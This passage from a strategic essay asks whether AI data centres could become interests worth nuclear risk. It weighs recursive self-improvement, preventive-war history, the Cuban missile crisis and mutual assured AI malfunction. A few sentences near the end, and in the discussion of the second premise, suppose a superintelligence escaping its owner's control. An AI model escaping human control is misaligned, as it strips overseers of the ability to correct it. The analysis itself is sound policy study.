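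Fearon's case is strongest for countries such as the United States and Russia, which have so many weapons of several kinds that their enemies would need several breakthroughs at once. The case is weaker for a country with a few dozen warheads and little money for decoys. No public evidence suggests that AI yet lets any state find all of a major rival's submarines or mobile launchers, but this is weak evidence about what a future system could do. A government could reasonably give the first premise some chance of being true, though it would have trouble justifying a high probability.

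### Premise 2: the lead would last

A short lead in AI might be useless. Even a brilliant weapon design can't threaten anyone until the weapon has been manufactured and tested and the military has trained to use it, and Fearon notes that each stage involves thousands of decisions by people who may disagree. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) adds that a decisive advantage might require AI many generations ahead of a rival's. On an imaginary scale of capability, a country at level 30 might defeat one at level 15 but not one at level 29.

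People who expect a lasting lead usually argue that it would come from AI that improves AI. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI that is as good as the best human researchers and works 100 times as fast. Its owner makes 10,000 copies, which design the next generation without human help. Even if this made overall progress only ten times as fast, a decade of development would fit into a year. Hendrycks and colleagues think the first country to automate AI research in this way might keep its lead for years or indefinitely.

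AI companies already use AI heavily in their own research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The figure is the company's own, and writing code is only part of research, since someone still has to choose which experiments are worth running.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the supply of chips stayed fixed. Better algorithms let a developer get more capability from the same computing power, and a more capable AI can then help find still better algorithms. But the easiest improvements usually come first, so later ones take more work.

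Their basic condition is:

a + b × c > 1

Each letter is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. The direct effect of today's algorithms on the pace of further improvement is a, the effect of AI capability on that pace is b, and the effect of better algorithms on AI capability is c. If a is 0.4, b is 0.5 and c is 0.8, the total (a + bc) is 0.8, so a 10% improvement in algorithms raises the pace of further improvement by only about 8%, and growth gradually slows. If AI became twice as useful in research and b rose to 1, the total would be 1.2 and growth would accelerate.

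To estimate where AI research stands now, Cunningham and colleagues used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. They calculated that each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself. They estimate that the actual gain since coding agents appeared is roughly 9%, and they think it has been rising. The calculation depends on what AI companies have reported about their engineers' productivity, so the true figure could be considerably higher or lower. It suggests that the acceleration has not started, but does not rule it out in the next few years.

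Even if AI starts to improve itself, the improvement may not continue. Cunningham and colleagues list shortages of human judgement, data and computing power for experiments as possible bottlenecks. AI might also become much better at improving its own scores on research tasks without becoming much better at other work. A country could then lead the world in AI research and still be slow to produce a submarine detector.

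Current leads in AI are short. In May 2026, Edwards and Emberson estimated in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Developers of open models publish the trained files for anyone to run, while those of closed models keep them private. The average gap was eight points on the index, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and seven points, so the gap has changed little.

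The best open models now come mostly from China. In Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. Both scores are uncertain by several points, so Kimi K2.6 may have been level with Gemini 3 Pro or well behind it.

The true gap could be longer. *How far behind are open models* found that public tests understate it by almost half, perhaps because developers prepare their models for tests they can see. Open models also trailed by about seven months on Epoch AI's test of reasoning about furniture assembly. Neither figure compares countries directly. American companies may have better models they haven't released, and Chinese companies keep some of theirs closed.

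Anthropic told investors, in a pitch quoted by Amadori and colleagues, that the companies that trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". By these figures, competitors were still only months behind in the spring of 2026, which counts against the prediction, though the later cycles have barely begun.

A rival can also shorten a lead without matching the research. It can steal the trained model, or train its own on the answers the leader's model gives, a method called distillation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that experts generally place AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, while only level five would stop a determined attack by a major state. They doubt that companies can close that gap within a few months. AI might eventually help defenders more than thieves, but until then a government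 could not be sure that it still had a lead.

A four-month lead might become decisive if AI progress became much faster. A country following the leader's path would stay four months behind, but each month would contain more progress. At ten times today's speed, four months would bring as much progress as 40 months at the present rate, slightly longer than the time between the releases of GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The second premise is therefore weak at the present pace and much stronger if progress accelerates, provided that the leader stays in control of its own AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that rapid acceleration would make losing control more likely, in which case no country would have the advantage.

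### Premise 3: nothing could replace the buildings and chips in time

AI developers have concentrated enormous amounts of computing power in a few places. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) describes the largest known system in March 2025, xAI's Colossus in Memphis. It had about 200,000 chips, cost roughly $7 billion including supporting hardware, and drew about 300 megawatts. The largest sites have since approached a gigawatt, the output of a large nuclear reactor. The United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the paper's dataset and China about 15%, but the dataset covered only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing power.

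An enemy could therefore do a great deal of damage with a few missiles, but the owner could start replacing its losses at once. xAI said it built the first part of Colossus, with 100,000 chips, in 122 days by using an empty factory. According to Nvidia, the four largest American cloud companies bought 1.3 million of its Hopper chips in 2024. Less than two months of those purchases would have replaced all the chips in Colossus, if the government had been willing to take chips from other customers.

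Replacement would be much slower in a large war. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) models a country's AI capacity as depending on chips, electricity, water and skilled workers, each of which takes a different time to increase. A shortage of any one can limit total capacity. A country with a stockpile of chips could not use them if an attack had destroyed the transformers that supplied the power. If the war had closed Taiwan's chip factories, the chips in existing data centres might be impossible to replace for years.

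Burying data centres would make them harder to destroy but also harder to replace. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, adding several years. It would also be difficult to cool and expand. A country that spent years building such a site might have more reason to call it irreplaceable than a country with a dozen ordinary sites.

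A trained model would survive the loss of its data center if the company kept a copy elsewhere. The model consists of numbers called weights, and a trillion of them take up only a terabyte or two, which fits on a portable drive. The company could load the model onto other chips the same day, but it could not run as many copies. If a country had been running 10,000 copies of a model as researchers and lost 60% of its chips, it could still run about 4,000. Its work would slow down, but it would not have to train the model again.

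Better algorithms would make up for part of the lost computing power. Cunningham and colleagues note that the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early AI model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 per year. If the newest models improved at the same rate, a country that lost 60% of its computing power would need about a year to recover through better algorithms alone. Its rival would also be improving during that time, so the attack would still set the country back by about a year. Results for a model as small as GPT-2 may not apply to the largest models.

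Developers may come to depend less on single sites. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect better methods of spreading training across many sites to eventually make large data centres unnecessary for advancing the frontier. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model on computers in five countries, but it was far smaller than the leading models because sending data between distant sites slows training. Dispersal is therefore a stronger argument against the premise for the 2030s than for next year.

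The second and third premises are also hard to reconcile. If progress requires vast numbers of experiments, the buildings are hard to do without, but a shortage of chips also weakens the feedback that would make a lead last. If AI can improve itself mostly through clever software, the feedback is stronger but the buildings matter less. Both premises could be true if one country had far more chips than its rival and could keep that advantage, which is roughly what American export controls are meant to achieve. Even then, losing one site would hardly matter. For the premise to hold, an attack would have to be large enough to put the rival ahead and keep it there.

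### Premise 4: leaders would see it in time

The strict definition of a vital interest concerns what a state would do, so leaders only have to believe the first three premises, even if they are false. Carter's government, for example, believed a mistaken forecast about Soviet oil. In the same collection as Fearon's essay, Karl Mueller stresses that stability depends on what leaders expect of AI, regardless of what it can actually do. Kreps and colleagues' editors conclude that a leader might attack out of fear of a disarming strike that was technically impossible.

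Leaders would also have to become convinced while the race was still close and the evidence was still disputed. Once a rival had a decisive advantage, risking nuclear war would save nothing. If leaders became convinced ten years too soon, they would have little evidence to show a sceptical public or an adversary.

Governments have missed changes of this size before. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, CIA analysts still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. The Americans discovered the test from the radioactive dust it left, but an improvement in an AI company's algorithms leaves nothing that a satellite or aircraft could detect.

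Even someone inside the company might find the signs confusing. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model much like the economists', in which feedback speeds up progress while the growing difficulty of research slows it down. The model's "reproduction number" is above one when each improvement leads to a larger one in the next generation. In this model, AI progress can begin to feed on itself before anyone sees it speed up. Progress can also be very fast without feeding on itself, for example because companies keep buying more chips. A government watching only test scores could therefore raise the alarm too late or for the wrong reason.

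Better measurements exist in principle, but companies keep most of them private. Cunningham and colleagues say the most useful would be how fast algorithms are improving inside AI companies, how the companies divide their research spending, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. A government could demand this information from its own companies. It would have to spy to get the same information about a rival's companies, and it might not trust what it found.

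Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the collection, thinks the main danger is a long period when nobody is sure how far a rival has got. If so, leaders might act on the fourth premise too readily. No nuclear-armed government appears to have publicly endorsed all of the first three premises so far. The White House's 2026 technology strategy comes closest. It warns that artificial general intelligence could bring new kinds of threat, but this falls far short of a judgement that losing particular data centres would end the country's independence.

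### Compute as a direct interest

Frontier compute could be a direct interest only if losing it would end the state's independence, which requires all four premises to be true. The expected loss falls quickly when several premises must hold at once. Suppose a country values its independence at 60, on the scale where nuclear war is a loss of 100. If its leaders give each of the first three premises a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, the probability that all three hold is 12.5% and the expected loss is 7.5. If they give each premise an 80% chance, the expected loss is about 31, and at 20% it is about 0.5.

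A hypothetical case shows how much can depend on one premise. Country A leads country B in AI by four months, and three sites hold two-thirds of A's frontier compute. In a crisis, B threatens to destroy the sites with conventional missiles unless A shuts them down. A's leaders give each of the first three premises a 50% chance of being true. If standing firm would certainly save the sites unless nuclear war broke out, they could accept a risk of nuclear war of up to 7.5%.

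Then the engineers report that they could restore the lost capacity within eight months from chips already on order, while the generals think B would need a two-year lead to build anything decisive. The leaders cut their estimate for the third premise to 10%, and the acceptable risk falls to 1.5%, even though their view of superintelligence has not changed.

### Compute as an interest by commitment

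A government could avoid the argument about superintelligence by promising to defend a data centre, even an ordinary one. If others believed the promise, breaking it would damage the government's reputation, as abandoning West Berlin would have done.

The United States has come close to such a promise in the Gulf. In October 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that treats any armed attack on Qatar's territory, sovereignty or "critical infrastructure" as a threat to American peace and security. A data centre might count as critical infrastructure. But the order does not mention AI or nuclear weapons, and a later president could revoke it unilaterally.

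Clancy and Naugle describe Iran's threat in the spring of 2026 to destroy Stargate UAE, a $30 billion AI data centre project in the United Arab Emirates. Iran did not carry out the threat. Washington did not offer a nuclear guarantee for the site, so the case does not show whether such a guarantee would have been believable.

Suppose that it does, and that a nuclear-armed opponent prepares to destroy the site at night, when few people are there. The building is worth 0.2 to the United States, and its partnerships in the Gulf are worth 15. If abandoning the site would raise the chance of losing those partnerships by 10 percentage points, the expected loss is 1.7. If the partners care more about American air defences than about a promise to defend computers, and the chance rises by only 1 point, the expected loss is 0.35. Most of the larger loss comes from the partnerships, but more than half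 of the smaller one is the building, which insurance could pay to rebuild. An opponent who expected the smaller loss could reasonably doubt that a president would risk American cities over the site.

Troops at the site would make the promise easier to believe, as they did in West Berlin, but the United States would then mainly be defending its soldiers. The promise therefore doesn't depend on AI having any particular properties, though it is hard to believe.

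### Compute as a derived interest

The derived route requires the fewest assumptions about AI. Governments already treat their retaliatory forces as vital, so the computers would only need to be indispensable to nuclear command, warning or defence. Whether they are indispensable is an engineering question about what would stop working if they failed. Nobody would have to predict who will win an AI race or persuade an opponent that the computers matter for their own sake.

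Nuclear forces probably depend very little on frontier data centres at present. They mostly use dedicated equipment, and no government has said publicly that it needs such a data centre to detect an attack or order a launch. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but their agreement does not rule out AI in warning, planning and missile defence. The air-gapping that Fearon recommends would keep the most important systems away from commercial data centres, making it harder for those data centres to qualify as a vital interest on this basis.

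A government could still create the dependence gradually. Suppose a country uses a large AI model to combine signals from its satellites and radars and tell warheads from decoys. The model works so well that the military gives up its older software and most of its analysts. Only two data centres can run the model fast enough, and both also serve banks and airlines. During a conventional war, an enemy destroys one to disrupt the economy and targets the other.

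If losing the second site would raise the chance of a devastating nuclear attack from 1% to 11%, and such an attack counts as a loss of 100, the site is worth 10. Its owner might run a serious risk of nuclear war to save it. The enemy, who thinks it is attacking a bank's computers, may not realize this. If the military had kept the old software and analysts, losing the site might raise the chance of an attack by only half a percentage point, and the site would be worth 0.5.

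This route would protect only the computers that nuclear forces could not do without. In the example, those are the computers at the two sites running the warning model. It would not protect a much larger data centre nearby that was training the most capable AI in the world, unless that data centre could take over the two sites' work.

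## Protecting one's own compute and stopping a rival's

A government might accept a nuclear risk to keep its data centre, and a rival might accept one to destroy it. The two governments would be acting on different beliefs, and one may have a great deal at stake when the other has very little, though people often reduce both decisions to how much AI matters.

The owner would have to believe that losing the computers would do it lasting harm and that fighting could prevent some of that harm. The rival would have to believe that the AI would give the owner a decisive advantage, that the owner would use this advantage against the rival, and that an attack would stop this in time. An owner that sees its data centre as a business asset may share none of the rival's beliefs.

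### How far each side might go

Suppose an enemy is attacking a country's data centres with conventional missiles. The country can't get back the ones it has lost, and it could replace any further losses within a year or two. On the scale where nuclear war is a loss of 100, the lasting harm it can still prevent is only 2. If fighting on has an even chance of preventing that harm, then by the formula for critical risk the country could accept about a 1% chance of nuclear war.

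The attacker, by contrast, expects the owner's AI to subject it permanently, which it counts as a loss of 40. It gives its attack a 30% chance of stopping the programme, but even at those odds it could accept a nuclear risk of about 17%. The table adds two variations. All the figures are illustrative.

| Government | Loss at stake (L) | Chance of success without nuclear war (q) | Critical risk |
|---|---|---|---|
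| Owner that could rebuild | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0% |
| Rival certain of subjection | 40 | 0.3 | 16.7% |
| Rival that thinks subjection 10% likely | 4 | 0.3 | 1.2% |
| Owner that expects subjection if it loses the sites | 40 | 0.5 | 25% |

The rival that is certain of subjection has twenty times as much to lose as the owner that could rebuild, so it could accept more than sixteen times as much risk, even though its plan is less likely to work. The two rivals have the same missiles, targets and chances of success, and differ only in how likely they think subjection is. A new intelligence report or a persuasive adviser could therefore turn a cautious government into a reckless one, even if the owner's programme stayed the same.

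An owner that judges the danger by its own stake could therefore badly misjudge its rival. It might assume that nobody would risk nuclear war over buildings that insurance would pay to replace, and ignore warnings from a government that believes it is defending its independence. If both sides understood the stakes, the owner in the first row would do better to slow the project or admit inspectors than to match the risks its rival would take. The fourth row is more dangerous because an owner that also fears subjection might not give way, and both governments could then rationally press on at a 15% risk.

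The rival's figures hold only if it must either attack or submit. It might instead steal the owner's model or speed up its own research. If those methods gave it an even chance of avoiding subjection, the loss an attack could prevent would fall from 40 to 20, and the critical risk would fall to about 7%. A successful attack may also only postpone the danger. If the owner rebuilt in two years and then subjugated the rival, the attack would have gained the rival two years of independence, which is worth much less than 40 unless the rival used the time to catch up.

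### The American debate on preventive war, 1945–1954

An attack on a rival's AI programme would be preventive, meant to stop the rival from becoming stronger later. For almost a decade after 1945, the United States debated a much larger preventive attack on the Soviet Union. Few expected the American nuclear monopoly to last. Hendrycks and colleagues note in *Superintelligence Strategy* that even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, better known for his pacifism, proposed striking the Soviet Union first.

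The debate grew more urgent after the Soviet Union tested a bomb. In April 1950 the planning paper NSC 68 considered a surprise attack and rejected it. The paper argued that many Americans would find such an attack repugnant, that atomic bombing alone would probably not make Moscow surrender, and that Soviet armies could still take over most of Europe and Asia.

Some officials disagreed in public. That August the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, told a crowd in Boston that Americans should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the State Department disowned the speech. Days later the air force suspended the head of its Air War College, Major General Orvil Anderson, who had told a reporter that he could destroy Russia's atomic bases within a week. President Truman then said on television and radio that preventive war was the weapon of dictators.

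President Eisenhower privately reopened the question of preventive war after the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device in August 1953. He wrote to his secretary of state that if deterrence became too expensive to sustain, the government might have to ask whether its duty to future generations was to start a war at the best moment. The next spring, a study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff suggested considering whether to deliberately bring on a war before Soviet forces became more dangerous. The army's chief of staff, Matthew Ridgway, objected strongly. At the end of 1954, the government's basic security policy formally ruled out preventive war.

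Leaders considering an attack on a rival's AI programme would face some of the problems that Truman and Eisenhower faced. Both presidents had to judge what a rival would do with a capability it was still developing, and they had poor intelligence about how soon it would be ready. Waiting made an attack more dangerous. The advocates of war believed that their country would never again be in such a good position to fight, and a frightened rival in AI might believe the same.

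But when American leaders discussed war with the Soviet Union, the United States was the stronger side and wanted to stay ahead. A state considering an attack on a rival's data centres might be the weaker side, trying not to be left behind. American leaders had also seen what an atomic bomb did to a city, while nobody has seen AI defeat a nuclear power. Their war would have aimed to defeat the entire Soviet Union, whereas an attack on data centres could have a much narrower aim, which might make it more tempting.

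American planning to stop China from getting nuclear weapons is closer in scale. In 1963 and 1964, officials in Washington studied ways to destroy China's nuclear facilities and sounded out Moscow about joint action, but the Soviet government wasn't interested. President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack in September 1964, and China tested its bomb the following month. The United States held back even though it could have struck a few sites in a country without nuclear weapons, with far less danger than an attack on an American or Chinese data centre would carry today.

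Historians can't easily separate the causes of this restraint. Leaders may have thought an attack would fail, found it immoral, or expected to deter a nuclear-armed Soviet Union. In the formula's terms, q or L may have been low. Whatever their reasons, two presidents turned down a preventive war when the Soviet Union could still do relatively little damage to American cities. This counts against any prediction that a great power will attack whenever a rival seems about to overtake it.

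### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962, the United States ran a serious risk of nuclear war to stop a rival's build-up. American spy planes had photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. President Kennedy announced a naval blockade on 22 October and demanded that the Soviets remove the missiles. Six days later, Khrushchev agreed in return for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a secret promise to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

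According to his adviser Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, later thought the chance of nuclear war had been no more than about one in a hundred. These estimates imply very different stakes for a blockade to be worth the risk. Suppose nuclear war counts as a loss of 100, and a blockade that avoided war had an even chance of working. Accepting a one-in-three risk of nuclear war would then make sense only if leaving the missiles in Cuba was a loss of at least 50. At a one-in-a-hundred risk, a loss of 2 would have been enough.

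Neither figure shows how much Kennedy would have risked. The remark Sorensen reported was about war, which might have stayed conventional, and a president who survives a crisis can easily misjudge how dangerous it was. Nearly a hundred short-range nuclear weapons were already in Cuba, and the Americans planning an invasion did not know about them.

Kennedy's advisers also disputed how much the missiles affected the balance of power. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, thought they changed little, because many times more American nuclear weapons could reach the Soviet Union than Soviet ones could reach the United States. The Joint Chiefs of Staff disagreed. Kennedy said afterwards that the missiles would have changed the balance politically, because they would have appeared to change it. An AI project could likewise alarm a government mainly because of what other countries would conclude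 if the project succeeded.

Kennedy faced a deadline, as a government trying to stop a rival's AI project might, because the missiles would be harder to remove once they were operational. But he knew much more than such a government would, since he had photographs of the missiles and could count them as they left. Photographs of a data centre don't show whether its machines are training a dangerous model or serving a bank, and the owner could restart a model it claimed to have shut down. The Soviet missiles were also in Cuba, so Khrushchev could give them up without letting anyone attack or search Soviet territory.

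### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues want to use the threat of preventive attack to keep the peace. They call their proposal mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed in return. Under MAIM, if one state aggressively tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. The expectation of sabotage is meant to deter every state from trying.

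The sabotage would escalate in steps. A state would start by spying on the project and then might secretly tamper with a training run, the long computation that produces a new model. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centres or their power supply, first with cyberweapons and eventually with bombs. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI projects are so easy to sabotage that MAIM already describes relations between the leading AI powers, whether or not their governments have adopted it as policy.

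The case for MAIM depends heavily on the expectation that the conflict will stay limited to AI projects. There are reasons to share that expectation. A remote data centre has few people in it, so an attack could do great damage while killing hardly anyone. The owner would gain little from nuclear retaliation, which could not restore the computers. In March 2026 the United States lost data centres in the Gulf to Iranian drones without making a nuclear threat, although Iran had no nuclear weapons.

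But the expectation fits badly with the rest of the argument. Rivals would bomb a data centre in a nuclear-armed country only if they thought its AI was close to giving that country a decisive advantage. If the owner agreed, it would have far more at stake than the cost of the buildings. It might expect the attackers to finish their own AI while it rebuilt, which is the situation in the fourth row of the table. Strikes are most likely to stay limited when the owner doesn't share the rival's belief that the AI is decisive.

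The targets would also be deep inside the owner's territory. To reach them, an attacker might have to blind radars and destroy air defences that also help protect nuclear forces. Officers watching missiles cross the border could not be sure which were heading for data centres or whether their warheads were conventional. Acton fears such misinterpreted warning during a conventional war, whereas here the attack itself would start the war.

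### Objections to MAIM and the replies

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), researchers at the RAND Corporation, examined the proposal and its implications for AI policy in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Mazarr later summarised their objections and proposed an alternative in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

The first objection is that the threat is not credible. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. If he is right, the last step of escalation would be nuclear war, which MAIM is supposed to avoid. But the number of targets depends on what an attacker needs to destroy. Most of the training for the newest models may happen at a few huge sites, and wrecking those could delay a project even if hundreds of smaller sites survived.

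An attacker would also have to know when to act. Progress towards superintelligence has no obvious threshold that would justify starting a war, and Mazarr doubts that intelligence about a rival's AI would be reliable enough. A country that advanced very quickly might pass the danger point before anyone attacked, then use its new AI to prevent an attack, so its rivals would want to attack early, before they had good evidence. Mazarr fears that each side would watch the other with near paranoia, ready to attack on an ambiguous sign.

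He also thinks MAIM reverses the logic of mutual assured destruction, which kept the peace because neither side could disarm the other with a first strike. MAIM would make the threat of a first strike permanent. A country with secure submarines could wait to find out whether an alarm was false, but under MAIM a country that waited might lose its chance to stop its rival.

According to Mazarr, Hendrycks answered his critics in an essay written with Adam Khoja and published by AI Frontiers. They reply that the tension comes from building superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. States that saw an AI project as an imminent threat to their survival would probably threaten to sabotage it whatever the theorists recommended. Hendrycks and Khoja believe stabilising measures could turn this impulse into a system of deterrence. They also discuss red lines, the announced limits that a project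 must not cross, and whether MAIM can shape states' perceptions of risk.

The reply explains persuasively where the tension comes from, but it is less persuasive as a defence of making the threat a policy, because a government that announces it will bomb data centres gives its rival a reason to hide or bury them and to finish sooner. Agreeing on a red line also does not remove the problem of detecting violations.

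IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* assesses the argument premise by premise, beginning with whether China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed artificial superintelligence (ASI). It notes that modelling each country as a single decision-maker fits China better than the United States, where private companies make many of the key decisions about AI. A company could start the project that alarmed Beijing without anyone in Washington having decided to seek dominance. The US government would probably become more involved after an act of sabotage, but the crisis would already have begun.

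### Which state would attack?

RAND researchers Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash made the most direct study of this question in 2025. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, they asked whether the race for artificial general intelligence (AGI) could tempt states into war. They identified the conditions that make preventive attacks attractive and applied them to three AGI scenarios, but did not try to estimate a numerical probability of war.

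Clark (2025), in issue 430 of the AI research newsletter *Import AI*, quotes four main variables in leaders' decisions about preventive action. The first is the kind of shift in power they expect, including its size and duration. The second is how well preventive strategies would work, and the third is what the state would lose by using them. The fourth is whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, either because the rival will attack or because it will make excessive demands once it is stronger.

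These variables roughly match the terms of the formula. The expected shift in power and the rival's likely behaviour determine L, the effectiveness of an attack is q, and the danger of nuclear war is the most serious of the costs. A shift in power alone would not justify an attack. Britain has no reason to bomb American data centres, however far behind it falls, because it doesn't expect the United States to subjugate it.

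Burdette and Demelash found the danger of attack greatest where leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect change to be rapid and the first country's lead to last. If AI spreads slowly through armies and economies, leaders can hope to catch up and have less reason to attack. In the abstract of the final version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, Burdette and Demelash rate the absolute probability of war as low and judge an attack more likely to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

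That last finding means the country already in the lead is more likely to attack. One possible reason is that a country with AGI would know what the technology could do, while its rivals were still guessing. Its AI might also make an attack easier. Suppose the leader would lose 10 if its monopoly ended, and its AI gave an attack a 0.8 chance of success. The leader could then accept up to about an 8% risk of nuclear war. If AI-assisted defences also halved the damage it expected from such a war, the limit would rise to about 17%, as high as the limit for the rival certain of subjection.

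Policy analysts are already debating the idea of an American attack on a Chinese AGI project. *Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by CNAS, a Washington research institute, examines how AGI might affect competition between the two countries. Its author, Jacob Stokes, a former White House official, wants the government to study whether diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks and military strikes could stop China from achieving AGI first. He includes preventive strikes on data centres, and accepts that planners would have to weigh the risk of a general war. William Hartung, an arms analyst, called it the height of recklessness to strike data centres because of what they might do in future.

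A RAND paper, whose abstract was republished in Argentina as *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, used past power shifts and nuclear proliferation to examine when leaders might attack a rival's AI programme. It concluded that uncertainty about what AGI could do might make the pressure to attack especially strong, but might also discourage leaders from running great risks when they can't tell how large or near the danger is. In the worked example, leaders who are unsure whether subjection is 10% or 100% likely don't know whether the most risk they should accept is about 1% or 17%.

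In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) give more reasons to doubt that the United States or China would attack the other. Superintelligence is still only a theoretical possibility, and policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a programme, and bombing would mean attacking a nuclear power. They find it hard to imagine either country going to war over activity that appears harmless.

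They nevertheless think that either country might risk nuclear war rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage, and cite the Cuban missile crisis as a precedent. This would be especially likely if the rival's leading AIs were clearly improving themselves rapidly. Leaders who had dismissed the danger as science fiction could then change their minds within weeks, leaving little time for diplomacy.

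### Why racing could provoke an attack

People who want their country to build superintelligence first usually argue that it would be intolerable for a rival to do so. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts, without defending, the assumption that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. It argues that a rival government would then have as much reason to stop the project as the country building it has to finish it, which counts against trying to build it first.

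Katzke and Futerman allow three ways a race might not provoke an attack. The rival might not understand what ASI could do, but this contradicts the assumption that it does. The owner might keep the project secret, which they think is probably impossible given its size. Or the rival might expect to win, but that requires a close race, which the owner could easily lose.

An attack would have to come before the rival finished building its artificial superintelligence, and Katzke and Futerman expect it to be limited. The attacker might use cyberweapons, conventional missiles or even tactical nuclear weapons against data centres and chip factories. It might hope that the conflict would stay small because it would know that the rival also wanted to avoid a nuclear war. Katzke and Futerman point out that a non-nuclear option could make an attack more likely, because attacking would seem safer.

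Their argument is meant for people who already believe in a decisive advantage, and has much less force for anyone who doesn't. Even that belief does not always justify an attack. A rival in the second row of the table, certain of subjection, should still hold back if it thinks an attack has a 30% chance of leading to nuclear war. If it expected to attack twice because the owner would rebuild, and each attack carried a 10% risk, the combined risk would be 19%, which is also above its limit.

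Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as it believes the other will too. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. As an invented example, suppose mutual restraint is worth 3 to each country, a race between them is worth 1, and holding back while the other races is worth 0. If racing alone is worth 4, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and each should race. If the dangers of war and of losing control reduce that 4 to 2, each should hold back once it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do so.

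Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) starts from the prisoner's dilemma and reaches a gloomier result. In his first model, the United States and China would get the most economic growth by cooperating, but they end up sabotaging each other. The rivalry becomes less stable when he adds new "wonder weapons", repeated encounters and pre-emptive strikes. Cooperation becomes possible when he adds dangers that accumulate for both sides, such as misuse of AI or failure to control it.

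Much therefore depends on whether governments think the winner of the race would be safe. Rendall and colleagues argue that the winner might not be, because a superintelligence could escape its owner's control. A rival would then have a reason to destroy the project even if it trusted the owner completely. The owner would have the same reason if it came to believe that its AI was about to escape. Saving the data centre would then have no value, and the two governments would have an interest in shutting it down together.

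That would still leave the problem of checking that the other side had stopped. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic because they expect an ASI project to be separate from the rest of the economy and easy to distinguish from civilian AI. But today's largest developers sell their models to the public and use many of the same chips for research and for customers, so inspectors might find it harder to tell an ASI project from civilian AI than the paper assumes.

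### Making an attack less worthwhile

A government can also make its AI programme a less attractive target. In their RAND paper *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to prepare for the arrival of AGI without relying on being first. They recommend making the country's AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. They based this strategy on changes that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable.

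Burdette and Demelash also recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, so that progress does not depend on a few vulnerable sites. If this cut the attacker's chance of success from 0.3 to 0.1, the critical risk for a rival certain it would otherwise be subjugated would fall from about 17% to about 6%. The owner would also lose less in any one attack. Countermeasures against AI-enabled weapons instead reduce L in the formula, because a country that expects to keep its independence even if it loses the race has less reason to stop the winner.

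Under Resilient Equilibrium, Mazarr's alternative to MAIM, the United States and China would reassure each other by formally promising not to attack each other's AI programmes. They would also avoid using new capabilities in ways that suggest a plan to subjugate others. Mazarr admits there is too little trust for promises alone to solve the problem. He also wants the United States to gather better intelligence about China's progress and invest enough to avoid falling far behind.

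Reassuring a rival could matter more than hardening the sites. In the worked example, the frightened rival would still accept a risk of up to 6% after the sites were hardened. Convincing it that subjection was only 10% likely would lower that limit to 1.2% without moving any computers. But this is difficult when politicians and company executives speak publicly of winning the race and dominating the losers.

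Mazarr bases his plan on the prediction that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, through many small advances. No single moment would then let one country dominate the other, and he sees little sign that officials in either country expect such a moment. If he is wrong about the pace, the decision whether to attack might come before governments have built the resilience he recommends.

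Hiding data centres to protect them would also make them harder for inspectors to find, and a rival might take this as a sign that the owner was about to try for dominance. Dispersing and hardening the sites would take years, and a rival that already expected to be dominated would have a reason to attack before the work was finished.
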